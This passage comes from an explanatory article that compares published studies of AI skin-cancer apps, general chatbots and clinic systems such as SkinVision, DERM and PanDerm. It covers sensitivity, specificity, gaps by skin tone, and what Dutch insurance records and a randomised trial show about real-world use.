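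The apps named the right condition in 89 of 408 attempts (about 22%). An app that mistakes a melanoma for another cancer still gives the user a reason to see a doctor, so Shah and Agarwal also scored whether each answer was a cancer or something harmless. On this easier test, the average sensitivity was 46.6% and the average specificity was 72.1%.

| App | Cancers flagged (of 51) | Harmless lesions cleared (of 51) | Youden index |
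|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 30 (59%) | 41 (80%) | 0.39 |
| Rash Detector | 17 (33%) | 42 (82%) | 0.16 |
| Skin Scanner Dermatology & Acne | 26 (51%) | 31 (61%) | 0.12 |
| Rash ID | 22 (43%) | 33 (65%) | 0.08 |

The three paid apps did worse than ChatGPT, a free chatbot that wasn't built to detect skin cancer, and may have done no better than guessing. Rash ID, for example, flagged 22 of the 51 cancers and 18 of the 51 harmless lesions, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The same is true of the other two paid apps. ChatGPT flagged 30 of the cancers and 10 of the harmless lesions, which is too large a difference for chance to be a plausible explanation.

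Two of the four apps would have met Northwestern's specificity target, but none would have come near its sensitivity target. On average, the four missed 62.5% of melanomas. One picture showed a Kaposi sarcoma, a rare cancer that can form dark patches on the skin. ChatGPT, Rash Detector and Rash ID labeled it a harmless dark mark left by earlier inflammation, and Skin Scanner labeled it a bruise.

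The two studies' scores are not directly comparable. Shah and Agarwal included several rare cancers, such as lymphomas of the skin, which probably lowered sensitivity. They also left actinic keratosis, a common precancer, off their list of malignant diagnoses, so a warning about one would have counted as a false alarm. The Northwestern team, by contrast, wanted apps to catch precancers.

Shah and Agarwal also tried to improve ChatGPT by giving a custom version the other 554 pictures in the collection with their diagnoses. The custom version did no better. They suggest that the set was too small or that language models are the wrong tool for images. Another possible explanation is that the custom version never learned from the pictures. They built it with ChatGPT's own tools and told it to fine-tune itself, which may not have changed the underlying network.

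### What the tests show about skin tone

Pooling the four apps gives 136 attempts for each skin-type group, half of them on cancers.

| All four apps together | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition named correctly (of 136) | 34 (25%) | 30 (22%) | 25 (18%) |
| Cancers flagged (of 68) | 29 (43%) | 38 (56%) | 28 (41%) |
| Harmless lesions cleared (of 68) | 54 (79%) | 46 (68%) | 47 (69%) |

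The apps flagged cancers most often on the middle skin types and less often, at about equal rates, on the lightest and darkest. If skin tone had no effect, differences in sensitivity at least this large would still occur about one time in six (p = 0.167). Correct diagnoses fell steadily from light to dark skin, which looks more like bias but could also be due to chance.

That does not mean the apps work equally well on all skin. Each group contained only 17 different cancers, and each app's judgement of a cancer counted once towards the score. Even if all 68 judgements in a group were independent, the results would be consistent with sensitivity being about 15 percentage points lower or higher on the darkest skin than on the lightest. The only difference by skin tone that Shah and Agarwal call significant is in how often the apps agreed with one another. They agreed hardly more than chance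 would predict on the lightest skin, and moderately on the other two groups. Apps that agree can still be wrong, as the Kaposi sarcoma on dark skin showed.

A larger test from the same collection found a more striking gap, but it rests on very few melanomas. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 324 pictures. GPT-4o's first-choice diagnosis was correct for 100% of the melanomas on skin types I–II, 29% on types III–IV and 43% on types V–VI. The confidence intervals match counts of 5 out of 5, 2 out of 7 and 3 out of 7. The article used an approximate test, but an exact test is better suited to such small groups. It gives p-values of about 0.03 for the gap between types I–II and III–IV, and 0.08 for the gap between types I–II and V–VI.

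Housley and colleagues' evidence on false alarms is firmer because it draws on many more pictures. GPT-4o wrongly named melanoma significantly more often on the darkest skin than on the lightest. Skin tone may not be the whole cause, because the pictures of types V–VI included no basal cell carcinomas and so showed a different mix of lesions. When the researchers scored only whether GPT-4o called a lesion benign or malignant, they found no significant difference on darker skin.

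The most consistent sign of a gap between light and dark skin comes from an earlier test that Shah and Agarwal cite. Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues ran three purpose-built networks on the Stanford collection and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on where a developer sets the threshold. All three networks were mediocre on the lightest skin and worse on the darkest, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.57 for one, from 0.64 to 0.55 for another and from 0.61 to 0.50 for the third. Because they were tested on the same pictures, a harder set of lesions in the dark-skin group could have lowered all three scores.

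### General chatbots as skin checkers

Anyone with a phone can now show a mole to a general chatbot. The best result for chatbots on ordinary photographs comes from Boostani, Lallas and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi*. They asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the most likely diagnosis in each of 435 clinical photographs. GPT-4o caught 90.6% of the melanomas, which would have met Northwestern's first target. Its specificity was 79.4%, which would have missed the second by less than a percentage point.

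However, the task was easier than Northwestern's because every picture showed either a melanoma or an ordinary mole, with none of the other growths that people mistake for cancer, and no patient had skin darker than type III. At least one of the two models recognised 96.2% of the melanomas. But if a warning from either model counted as a positive result, only about 70% to 79% of the moles would be cleared, based on the models' separate specificities.

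The same GPT-4o model did far worse in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo* (2025). It identified 96.8% of melanomas but correctly ruled out melanoma in only 18.4% of the other lesions, much like the two Northwestern apps that warned about nearly everything. In a further test on lesions that were not melanoma, GPT-4o classified 25% correctly when the question allowed only two answers and 7% when it was open-ended.

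Newer models have not clearly done better. *From ABCD to AI* describes a March 2026 test of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and xAI's Grok 4 on 50 malignant and 50 benign lesions, all biopsied.

| Test | Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boostani and colleagues, clinical photographs | GPT-4o | 90.6% | 79.4% | 0.70 |
| Boostani and colleagues, clinical photographs | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6% | 90.6% | 0.70 |
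| Shah and Agarwal | GPT-4o | 58.8% | 80.4% | 0.39 |
| *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo* | GPT-4o | 96.8% | 18.4% | 0.15 |
| *From ABCD to AI* | Gemini 3 | 48% | 94% | 0.42 |
| *From ABCD to AI* | Grok 4 | 52% | 82% | 0.34 |
| *From ABCD to AI* | GPT-5 | 48% | 82% | 0.30 |

GPT-4o's Youden index ranges from 0.15 to 0.70 across three tests, a wider spread than between different models in any one of them. The pictures and the question evidently matter at least as much as the model. The table doesn't show whether GPT-5 is worse at this than GPT-4o, because no test included both.

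An easy mix of lesions can greatly inflate a chatbot's accuracy. Shah and Agarwal describe an earlier study in which ChatGPT named 81.2% of conditions correctly, but the test included ten melanomas and no ordinary moles to confuse them with. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, a 2026 review, reports modest results on basal cell carcinoma, with best accuracies of roughly 50% to 75% for ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

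In the March 2026 test, all three models missed the same 20 of the 50 malignant lesions, so a user who asked a second chatbot would often have received the same wrong answer. The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. Gemini 3's confidence averaged 85% when it missed a cancer, about the same as when it was right.

These results may not match what a user would see, because the researchers had to use a prompt that forced a choice between benign and malignant. Several newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, returned a refusal that cited safety rules about medical diagnosis, so their accuracy on this test is unknown. A refusal is safer than false reassurance if it comes with advice to see a doctor, but the user still does not know whether the mole might be cancerous.

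### A stronger system and 652 physicians

The best evidence that software can do much better is *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (2026), a study by Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology*. It compared three AI systems with 652 physicians on a bank of 1,117 cases. Each case included an ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image and some patient history. The physicians sorted the cases into nine diagnostic categories, 100 cases at a time.

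Thomas thought earlier contests between AI and doctors had been unfair to the doctors. In a talk for HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, he explains that his team added lookalikes and very rare tumours, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, to the melanomas and moles to make the test more like a real clinic.

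One of the three AI systems was an older neural network. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a foundation model, which is a large network trained on a broad range of images and then adapted to particular tasks. PanDerm's developers trained it on about two million images. One version used only the dermoscopic image, and the other also used the ordinary photograph and patient details.

| Reader | Correct category (of nine) |
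|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photograph and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians, average | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

The image-only PanDerm beat physicians with under three years' experience and matched those with three to ten. Thomas doubts that AI will catch up with the experts, because collecting more images with known diagnoses is expensive. There is little support for that forecast in the scores, since PanDerm improved on the older network by more than 15 points and now trails the experts by two.

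The ranking changed when the task was only to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. LaGrego reports that the image-only PanDerm correctly identified 94% of benign lesions, compared with 65% for the physicians. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, which implies it caught about 70% of the cancers. The most experienced physicians caught more. McNulty (2026) notes in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* that physicians accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers.

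PanDerm would therefore have failed Northwestern's sensitivity target at the threshold Anriot's team used. A lower threshold would help, but perhaps not enough. PanDerm's AUC was 0.91, so if the scores of malignant and benign lesions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of cancers would correctly clear about 73% of benign lesions. Anriot's cases were deliberately difficult, so a near miss is still impressive. It is also far better than the scanner apps' performance in January 2026.

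A weak consumer app does not show that the technology is weak. The better version of PanDerm worked from dermoscopic images, so its score does not show that a phone could match it. Some evidence for plain photographs is encouraging, including GPT-4o's best result. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 review, describes a marketed app that caught 80.0% of melanomas in a public picture set and cleared 95.0% of the harmless lesions. On the same set, 157 dermatologists had on average caught 89.4% of melanomas and cleared 64.4% of the harmless lesions. The review also reports that apps did less well on clinic patients.

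### Why image classifiers fail on new pictures

The most direct evidence comes from a public contest described in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022). The organisers gave developers 25,331 labelled dermoscopic images from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona, showing eight kinds of lesion. They then tested 129 algorithms from 64 teams on 8,238 other images, some of which showed kinds of lesion that had not appeared in training.

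The typical algorithm scored 68% on the Vienna images. On the Barcelona images, which the organisers had chosen to resemble everyday practice, it scored 49% on the eight familiar kinds of lesion and 42% when unfamiliar kinds were included. Both hospitals had supplied training images, so an unfamiliar hospital does not explain the drop from 68% to 49%. A developer who tested only on the Vienna set, a standard benchmark, would have expected much better results than the same software achieved on the Barcelona images.

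Unfamiliar lesions caused a different kind of failure. The contest allowed algorithms to answer that a lesion belonged to none of the eight categories, but they did so correctly only 6% of the time. Expert dermatologists managed 26%. The top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of the unfamiliar lesions as malignant. This is a plausible source of false alarms in apps, because people photograph scars and rashes that a network trained mainly on moles and tumours has never met. (Practical Dermatology attributes the 6% figure to the 2022 app test, but it comes from this contest.)

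Apps can also make the opposite error and rate rare cancers as low risk. esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition* describes a 2021 test of an app that its maker sold to the public as able to diagnose 95% of skin cancers. The app rated 5 of 28 Merkel cell carcinomas and 8 of 35 melanomas with little or no pigment as low risk. It also rated 62% of the examples of two common harmless growths as high risk. A second network, available only to researchers, did not list Merkel cell carcinoma among its top five guesses for any of the 28 pictures. The test did not establish whether this was because the disease was missing from the network's labels or because the tumours looked harmless.

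Small changes in a picture can also change the result. In 2021 Maria Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, ran what they called stress tests on networks that had matched dermatologists. According to HealthExec's *Skin cancer AI not quite ready for clinical primetime*, consecutive pictures were among the things that caused the networks to make errors. SkinVision warns of the same weakness, saying that repeated photographs of one spot may give different results.

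Incidental cues are harder to assess. Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they intend to remove, so a network could learn to associate ink with cancer. A ruler beside the lesion could have the same effect. Combalia and colleagues did not study rulers, but they compared images with and without pen marks, hair and open sores, and found that these features reduced accuracy in ways that varied with the diagnosis. But they did not add ink to otherwise identical pictures, so some of the difference may come from which lesions doctors choose to mark.

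Differences between training pictures and users' pictures are another likely cause. Adding the ordinary photograph and patient details made PanDerm less accurate, which surprised Anriot's team. McNulty reports that the team suspects PanDerm was trained on close-ups and therefore performed poorly on the more distant photographs in the test. The team also found that many of the cancers it missed were on the hands and feet, and suggests that public training sets contain too few melanomas from those places. Both explanations fit the results, but the team did not retrain the model to check them.

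Both the pictures and the mix of skin conditions differ between settings. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model developed on remote consultations would also work on photographs from patients and clinics. As the title indicates, it treats the mix of conditions as something developers can adjust for. Adjusting would be cheaper than collecting a whole new set of training pictures, but developers would need to know which conditions users will photograph.

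The same shortage of examples may explain weaker results on dark skin. Shah and Agarwal cite a finding that only 10.5% of skin images in medical textbooks show types V and VI, and most developers have trained their networks mainly on pictures of lighter skin. If the shortage is the cause, adding pictures of dark skin should narrow the gap. Shah and Agarwal's custom ChatGPT failed, but that is weak evidence against this idea because there are doubts about how it was built.

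Murad Alam, the Northwestern study's senior author, has suggested that developers have little commercial reason to meet a standard when none is required. That could explain why some paid apps do worse than a free chatbot, but so could poor training data or a lack of expertise. None of these tests compared developers who had to meet a standard with developers who did not. The app in the 2021 test of rare lesions was a certified medical device, yet it identified only 38% of the harmless growths as harmless, so certification alone did not ensure good results on difficult pictures.

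## Tests on patients in clinics

Testing an app during a clinic visit removes some of the doubts about stored pictures. Researchers can enrol every eligible patient in turn, use the kinds of phone people own, send suspicious lesions for biopsy and count the pictures the software rejects. In a study of DERM+, software that reads dermoscopic images taken with a phone, 82 of 1,074 lesions (8%) failed the image check, according to HealthDay's *AI based medical device has high accuracy for skin cancer* (2026). The share was higher in routine care. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that a hospital department in north-west England assessed with DERM, and the software could not use the pictures of 208 of them (17%). A dermatologist looked at those pictures instead, but a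 person at home whose photograph is rejected gets no answer.

Clinic tests differ from home use. Staff usually choose the lesion and hold the phone, and the patients have already decided to see a doctor. These studies leave out the people a wrong all-clear could harm most, those who would stay at home because of it.

### The newest study of SkinVision

SkinVision has more published tests than any other consumer app. The newest, from Ghent University Hospital in Belgium, was published in 2026 and used data collected between 2021 and 2023. The app's sensitivity was 83%, according to SkinVision's *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent*.

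Ghent University Hospital's registration of the trial, *Artificial intelligence based smartphone application for skin cancer detection*, describes a clinic for people with one or two worrying lesions, such as a changing mole or a sore that does not heal. Earlier experience there suggested that at least 13% would have skin cancer, including 4% with melanoma. If 130 of 1,000 such patients had cancer, an app with 83% sensitivity would miss about 22 of them.

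The company replies that an academic clinic sees unusually difficult cases, that staff photographed areas the app's instructions exclude, such as very hairy skin, and that they mostly used one type of phone. The objection about excluded areas is fair, although some users will ignore the instructions too. The objection about difficult cases is weaker, because someone with one or two worrying spots is much like the app's typical customer.

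SkinVision also says that it has updated the model several times since 2023 and that recent validations found a sensitivity of around 90%. Its response doesn't give the specificity for those validations or for the Ghent study. A lower threshold for flagging lesions could by itself explain the rise in sensitivity, so the new figure means little without the specificity.

*Cost-Effectiveness of an AI-Based Smartphone App* presents a cost model built alongside the Ghent trial, which included 1,458 patients. In the model, the skin cancer detection rate was 0.706 with the app and 0.922 with the comparison pathway. The app had a lower detection rate in every simulation, and in 44.1% of them it also cost more. These modelled results depend on the accuracy of the app version tested.

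### What doctors knew in 2020

Freeman and colleagues had little good evidence to draw on when they published their review in the *BMJ* in 2020. The nine studies analysed an average of 91 lesions each, and only four enrolled patients or lesions consecutively. Patients chose the spots in only two of the studies, and even in those, staff held the phone. Freeman and colleagues concluded that people could not rely on the apps to detect every melanoma or other skin cancer.

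In an early study of SkinVision in Germany, published in 2015, staff took at least three photographs of each of 195 lesions. The researchers excluded 20 lesions because the pictures were unusable and another 31 because different photographs of the same lesion gave conflicting results. Among the remaining 144 lesions, the original app flagged 73% of the 26 melanomas and cleared 83% of the rest. Such exclusions can make an app look more accurate than it is, because the figures omit cases where a user gets "low risk" from one photograph and "high risk" from the next. SkinVision has since replaced the version tested.

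Freeman and colleagues also examined a newer SkinVision study, which reported a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 78.3%. Of its 285 concerning lesions, 90 were melanomas from users who had uploaded a biopsy result after the app rated the spot as moderate or high risk. This group could not include melanomas that the app had rated low risk. But even if the new version detected all 90, it must have detected 181 of the other 195 (93%), so this selection explains only a little of the high sensitivity.

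The origin of the other 195 lesions is a bigger worry. Of these, 155 came from the Dutch clinic whose results appear in an earlier section. That clinic's test set contained only 35 concerning lesions, so at least 120 of the 155 must have come from outside it. The developers may have used lesions from outside the test set to recalibrate the app, in which case the new version was partly tested on lesions it had been tuned to recognise.

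### Why two SkinVision studies read so differently

Two studies from 2022 come closer to measuring how well the app works on patients. For *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App*, Sangers and colleagues (2022) tested it at several Dutch centres between January and August 2020. SkinVision paid for the study through an unrestricted grant but had no part in its design, analysis or writing.

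The 372 patients each had at least one suspicious lesion, and their median age was 71. The researchers ran the app on 418 suspicious lesions and, for comparison, 367 harmless-looking ones. They checked its results against the biopsy or, where there was no biopsy, a dermatologist's diagnosis. The app flagged 86.9% of the cancers and precancers and cleared 70.4% of the harmless lesions.

The app cleared 80.1% of the comparison lesions but only 45.5% of the suspicious lesions that proved harmless, so its overall specificity would have been lower if the researchers had photographed fewer comparison lesions. SkinVision's *For Healthcare Professionals* lists the study as having 785 lesions and a specificity of 80.1%, but that specificity is for the comparison lesions alone. The specificity for all the harmless lesions is almost ten percentage points lower.

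The app's accuracy also varied with the phone and the part of the body. Sensitivity was 91.0% on Apple phones and 83.0% on Android phones. The app caught a higher share of concerning lesions in skin folds than on smooth skin (92.9% against 84.2%), but it cleared a smaller share of harmless ones (56.6% against 72.0%). A lower threshold for flagging lesions would produce the same pattern. SkinVision now advises against photographing skin folds.

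The second study, *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022), took place at University Hospital Basel between January and June 2021. It enrolled 114 people at high risk of melanoma, 59 of whom had already had one. Staff used version 6.8.1 of the app on an iPhone SE to photograph every pigmented mole at least 3 mm across and any smaller one that looked suspicious, for a total of 1,204 lesions.

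Pathologists examined 61 of the lesions and found six melanomas. The app flagged five of the six and cleared 33 of the 55 other lesions, for a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 60.0%. Dermatologists also recognised five of the six melanomas, but they cleared 51 of the 55 other lesions. With so few melanomas, the exact 95% confidence interval for both sensitivities runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

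Most of the 1,204 lesions had no biopsy, so in a second analysis Jahn and colleagues compared the app with the combined assessment of a dermatologist and two clinic machines that score dermoscopic images. The app's sensitivity fell to 41.3%, and its specificity was 82.9%.

According to the published counts, the 41.3% means that the app flagged 31 of the 75 lesions that the dermatologist or at least one of the machines considered suspicious. The dermatologists flagged only nine lesions in the whole study, so at least 66 of the 75 were included only because a machine had flagged them. Most were probably harmless. The figure therefore mainly measures how often the app agreed with other software, and it does not show that the app missed most melanomas.

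Counting the app's warnings makes the two studies easier to compare. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and totals. The Basel calculation assumes that no lesion without a biopsy was a melanoma.

| | Sangers and colleagues | Jahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions photographed | 785 | 1,204 |
| What the app was meant to catch | Cancers and precancers | Melanomas |
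| Number of those present | 275 (35%) | 6 (0.5%) |
| Harmless or other lesions cleared | 70% | 82% |
| Warnings given | 390 | 224 |
| Warnings that were right | 239 (61%) | 5 (2%) |

The app cleared a larger share of harmless lesions in Basel than in the Dutch study, but nearly all its warnings in Basel were wrong because staff had photographed about 200 other lesions for every melanoma. More than a third of the lesions in the Dutch study were concerning, so a similar error rate made the app look moderately successful. The Basel patients had nearly every mole scanned and would have received about two warnings each on average.

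Jahn and colleagues overstate the app's over-detection in places. They write that it flagged 27 times as many lesions as dermatologists did, but the app flagged 224 and the dermatologists nine, which is about 25 times as many. They also estimate that following the app's warnings could mean removing 259 lesions for each melanoma found. In their own patients, removing all 224 flagged lesions would have found five melanomas, or one for every 45 removals. That is still much worse than the 9.6 removals per melanoma that they cite as typical for dermatologists.

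SkinVision has changed its model since both studies, so neither set of figures describes the app now on sale.

### Systems made for clinics

The best recent evidence from routine care is on the DERM software. A department in north-west England began using it in November 2024 for patients whose family doctors suspected skin cancer. Earnshaw and colleagues compared its assessments with the results of 353 biopsies. The software flagged 95.3% of the cancers but cleared only 21% of the harmless lesions. Dermatologists who saw the patients in person flagged 88.5% of the cancers and cleared 61% of the harmless lesions.

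The dermatologists' sensitivity was lower partly because the researchers scored the first diagnosis that each dermatologist wrote on the biopsy request. A dermatologist who wrote "harmless mole" but still took a biopsy therefore counted as having missed the cancer, although the patient got the right diagnosis.

The percentages imply that DERM missed seven of 148 cancers. It called four of them harmless, but a dermatologist checking its decisions sent those patients on to be seen. It labelled the other three actinic keratosis, a precancer, but one was an invasive melanoma. DERM may have missed more, because the department discharged 274 of the 1,230 lesions without an in-person appointment or a biopsy.

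DERM gave the exact diagnosis for only 28.6% of the biopsied lesions it had sent straight to a dermatologist, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists. Some of those errors are by design. If the software estimates a 95% chance of a harmless mole and a 5% chance of melanoma, it may report "melanoma" to be safe. The label is then a poor guide to what the lesion probably is, and Earnshaw and colleagues worry that it could sway the doctor who reads it. They suggest broader labels, such as "malignant" or "benign".

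The DERM+ study shows the same trade-off. Helen Marsden of Skin Analytics and her colleagues presented it in March 2026. They enrolled patients who already had a lesion selected for biopsy and photographed the lesion with an iPhone 11 fitted with a dermoscopic lens. Of the 992 lesions that passed the image check, 513 were malignant. HealthDay reports that DERM+ flagged 93.7% of the melanomas, all of the squamous cell carcinomas and 99.2% of the basal cell carcinomas, but cleared only 24.4% of the harmless lesions. It missed eight of the 126 melanomas and wrongly flagged 362 of the 479 harmless lesions.

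DermaSensor, a handheld device for family doctors, uses a lesion's optical or physical properties instead of an ordinary photograph. Its maker reports that the device had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7% in a study of 1,579 biopsied lesions. The family doctors in the study had a sensitivity of 83.0%.

SkinVision can be put beside these systems because Jahn and colleagues also quote the Dutch study's results measured against biopsy.

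| System | Sensitivity | Specificity among biopsied lesions |
|---|---|---|
| DERM, north-west England | 95.3% | 21% |
| DERM+ | 93.7% (melanoma only) | 24.4% |
| DermaSensor | 95.5% | 20.7% |
| SkinVision, Dutch study | 89.8% | 32.9% |

On lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy, the 2020 version of SkinVision was not clearly worse than the clinic systems. It missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms, which could simply reflect a higher threshold for flagging a lesion. The patients and the mix of cancers differed, so the table can't be used to rank the four systems, but it gives little reason to think that a system sold to clinics must be much better at distinguishing cancers from harmless lesions.

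In the Northwestern study, too, every harmless lesion had been biopsied, and the researchers wanted apps to clear 80% of them. None of these clinic systems came close to 80% on biopsied lesions. The dermatologists in north-west England, with a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 61%, would have missed both Northwestern targets. The two Northwestern apps that caught every melanoma but cleared no more than 15% of harmless lesions were only somewhat less specific than DERM.

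A clinic system can do better on an easier mix of lesions. In a Swedish trial, family doctors used a phone app on lesions they at least slightly suspected were melanoma. According to AJMC (2024), a managed-care news site, the app caught every invasive melanoma with a specificity of 92.6%, but missed two melanomas that had not yet grown below the skin's outer layer. The heading "The app missed no melanomas" in the University of Gothenburg's *AI based app can help physicians find skin melanoma* is therefore true only of invasive ones. The trial's main author co-founded the company that developed the app.

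Pooled results also look better than those from biopsied lesions alone. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* describes a review of 11 prospective studies in which AI had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, close to dermatologists' 78.6% and 75.2%. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, mainly because they used preselected lesions.

### Who deals with the errors

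False alarms from DERM usually do less harm than its low specificity suggests, because the patients already had an urgent referral and most would have seen a dermatologist anyway. Of the 711 lesions that went straight from DERM to an in-person appointment, 318 led to a biopsy and 393 did not. If the software safely clears even a fifth of referrals, it frees appointments for other people.

In the DERM+ study of patients already due for a biopsy, acting on every all-clear would have spared patients 117 unnecessary biopsies but left eight melanomas in place. Few doctors would accept that trade-off without looking at the lesions themselves. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* (2024) likewise describes DermaSensor's intended use as a second opinion on lesions that a clinician already finds suspicious, not as a standalone diagnosis.

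Doctors and software may also do better together than alone. The review *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* found three studies of clinicians working with AI on melanoma, with sensitivities of 83.3% to 100% and specificities of 83.7% to 87.3%. For clinic AI systems working alone, sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100%. Three studies are too few to show that the combination is reliably better, and the narrower range of results may partly reflect how few studies there were.

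At home, the user has to deal with the app's errors. Suppose 1,000 people each photograph one spot that worries them, and 130 of the spots are concerning, which is the rate of cancer the Ghent clinic expected. At the sensitivity measured in the Dutch study, SkinVision would flag 113 of the 130 and miss 17. It would also raise from 173 false alarms, if the harmless spots resembled the study's plain comparison lesions, to 474, if they resembled its suspicious ones. Many people who got a false alarm would book an appointment they did not need. Visits for harmless lesions rose in the Dutch trial of free access to the app.

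The 17 people with a wrong all-clear are in a worse position. In north-west England, a dermatologist's check caught four cancers that DERM had classed as harmless. SkinVision's dermatologists review photographs that the algorithm flags, so they can correct a false alarm but can't catch a melanoma that the algorithm has rated as low risk. An app used alone therefore needs higher sensitivity than one whose all-clears a doctor checks, and enough specificity that people keep taking its warnings seriously.

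Consumer apps and clinic systems are becoming harder to tell apart. Family doctors in the Netherlands who use the Medicom records system can now add SkinVision's check to it, according to ICT&health's *AI-huidcheck beschikbaar voor bijna 3.000 huisartsen*. In the other direction, Skin Analytics (2026) has announced certification of DERM Zero, which makes autonomous assessments using a standard smartphone. If it performs as DERM does on ordinary photographs, losing the dermoscopic lens will mainly increase false alarms.

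## What happens when ordinary people use the apps

Accuracy tests measure only whether an app's verdict is correct. The app helps or harms its users only through what they do next, such as booking or cancelling an appointment. The best evidence on this comes from the Netherlands, where about 30% of adults have free access to a skin-scanner app through their health insurance, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctors Express Concerns Over Skin Cancer Screening Apps Despite Benefits*.

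### Dutch insurance records

In 2019 the insurer CZ offered SkinVision free to 2.2 million adult customers, fewer than 1% of whom completed a scan. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared the insurance claims of 18,960 of these users with those of 56,880 customers who had not used the app. The researchers matched each user with three non-users of the same sex, age band, socio-economic status and skin cancer history, and with a similar number of other illnesses. Nearly nine in ten of the non-users also lived in the same area as their match.

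A claim is a dermatologist's bill, filed under a diagnosis category. It shows what kind of care someone received, but the researchers had no data on the type or stage of any cancer.

| Share of people with a claim for | App users | Matched non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Precancerous lesions | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Moles | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Other benign growths | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Skin problems unrelated to the app | 5.3% | 4.9% |

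Among users, 6.0% had a claim for a cancer or precancer, compared with 4.6% of non-users, which the researchers describe as a 32% increase. For moles and other benign growths, the shares were 5.9% and 1.7%. The gap between users and non-users was therefore three times as large for benign growths (42 people per 1,000) as for cancers and precancers (14 per 1,000).

Finding each extra person with a cancer or precancer cost €2,567, of which €1,843 went on the app itself and on care for benign lesions. The true cost was probably higher, because the calculation includes dermatology clinics but not visits to general practitioners. Smak Gregoor and colleagues cite about €2,323 per extra case for full-body examinations by American dermatologists and €4,141 for an Australian awareness campaign. They estimate that even an app that made no errors would have cost €1,119 per extra case, because of the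 cost of the app and treatment.

### Why extra diagnoses need not mean lives saved

The matching could not account for why people downloaded the app. Someone who has just noticed a changing mole is more likely than a neighbour of the same age to try a skin-scanner app, and more likely to see a doctor with or without one. One sign of this is that users who received only low-risk results still had benign claims at about twice the rate of their matched non-users (3.5% against 1.7%). By the published counts, these users account for roughly a quarter of all the extra benign claims.

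Random assignment deals with this problem, and the same Rotterdam group later ran the trial of nearly 20,000 people mentioned earlier, reported in *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*. The researchers offered SkinVision to three-fifths of the volunteers and left the rest to their usual care. SkinVision helped pay for the trial, but the researchers designed it. Within 12 months, 2.7% of those offered the app and 2.3% of the others had a skin cancer diagnosis. Chance could explain that difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly fewer diagnoses with the app to 0.85 percentage points more. Benign claims were made for 3.9% of those offered the app and 2.6% of the others, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

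If the extra cancers were real, offering the app led to about four more cancers being found and 13 more people having benign claims per 1,000 people. The ratio of benign claims to cancers is again about three to one, but both effects are much smaller than in the insurance records. This must be partly because the trial counted everyone who was offered the app, including people who never used it. The rest of the difference may be because the insurance study attributed visits to the app that worried people would have made anyway.

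The trial may also have understated the app's benefit. Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, told a conference she was "a bit flabbergasted" by the lack of extra cancer diagnoses, MDedge reports. She suspects that the control group was unusually keen to have spots checked. The volunteers knew what the trial was about, and the researchers told them to see their GP about any lesion that worried them. During the trial, 6.7% of volunteers were diagnosed with a cancer or precancer, compared with 2.4% of people who had not answered the invitation. The trial therefore compared the app more with a reminder to see a doctor than with doing nothing, and the app added little to that reminder, which costs far less.

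There were too few melanomas to draw any conclusions about them. The rates were 0.26% with the app and 0.31% without it, or roughly 30 cases in one group and 24 in the other.

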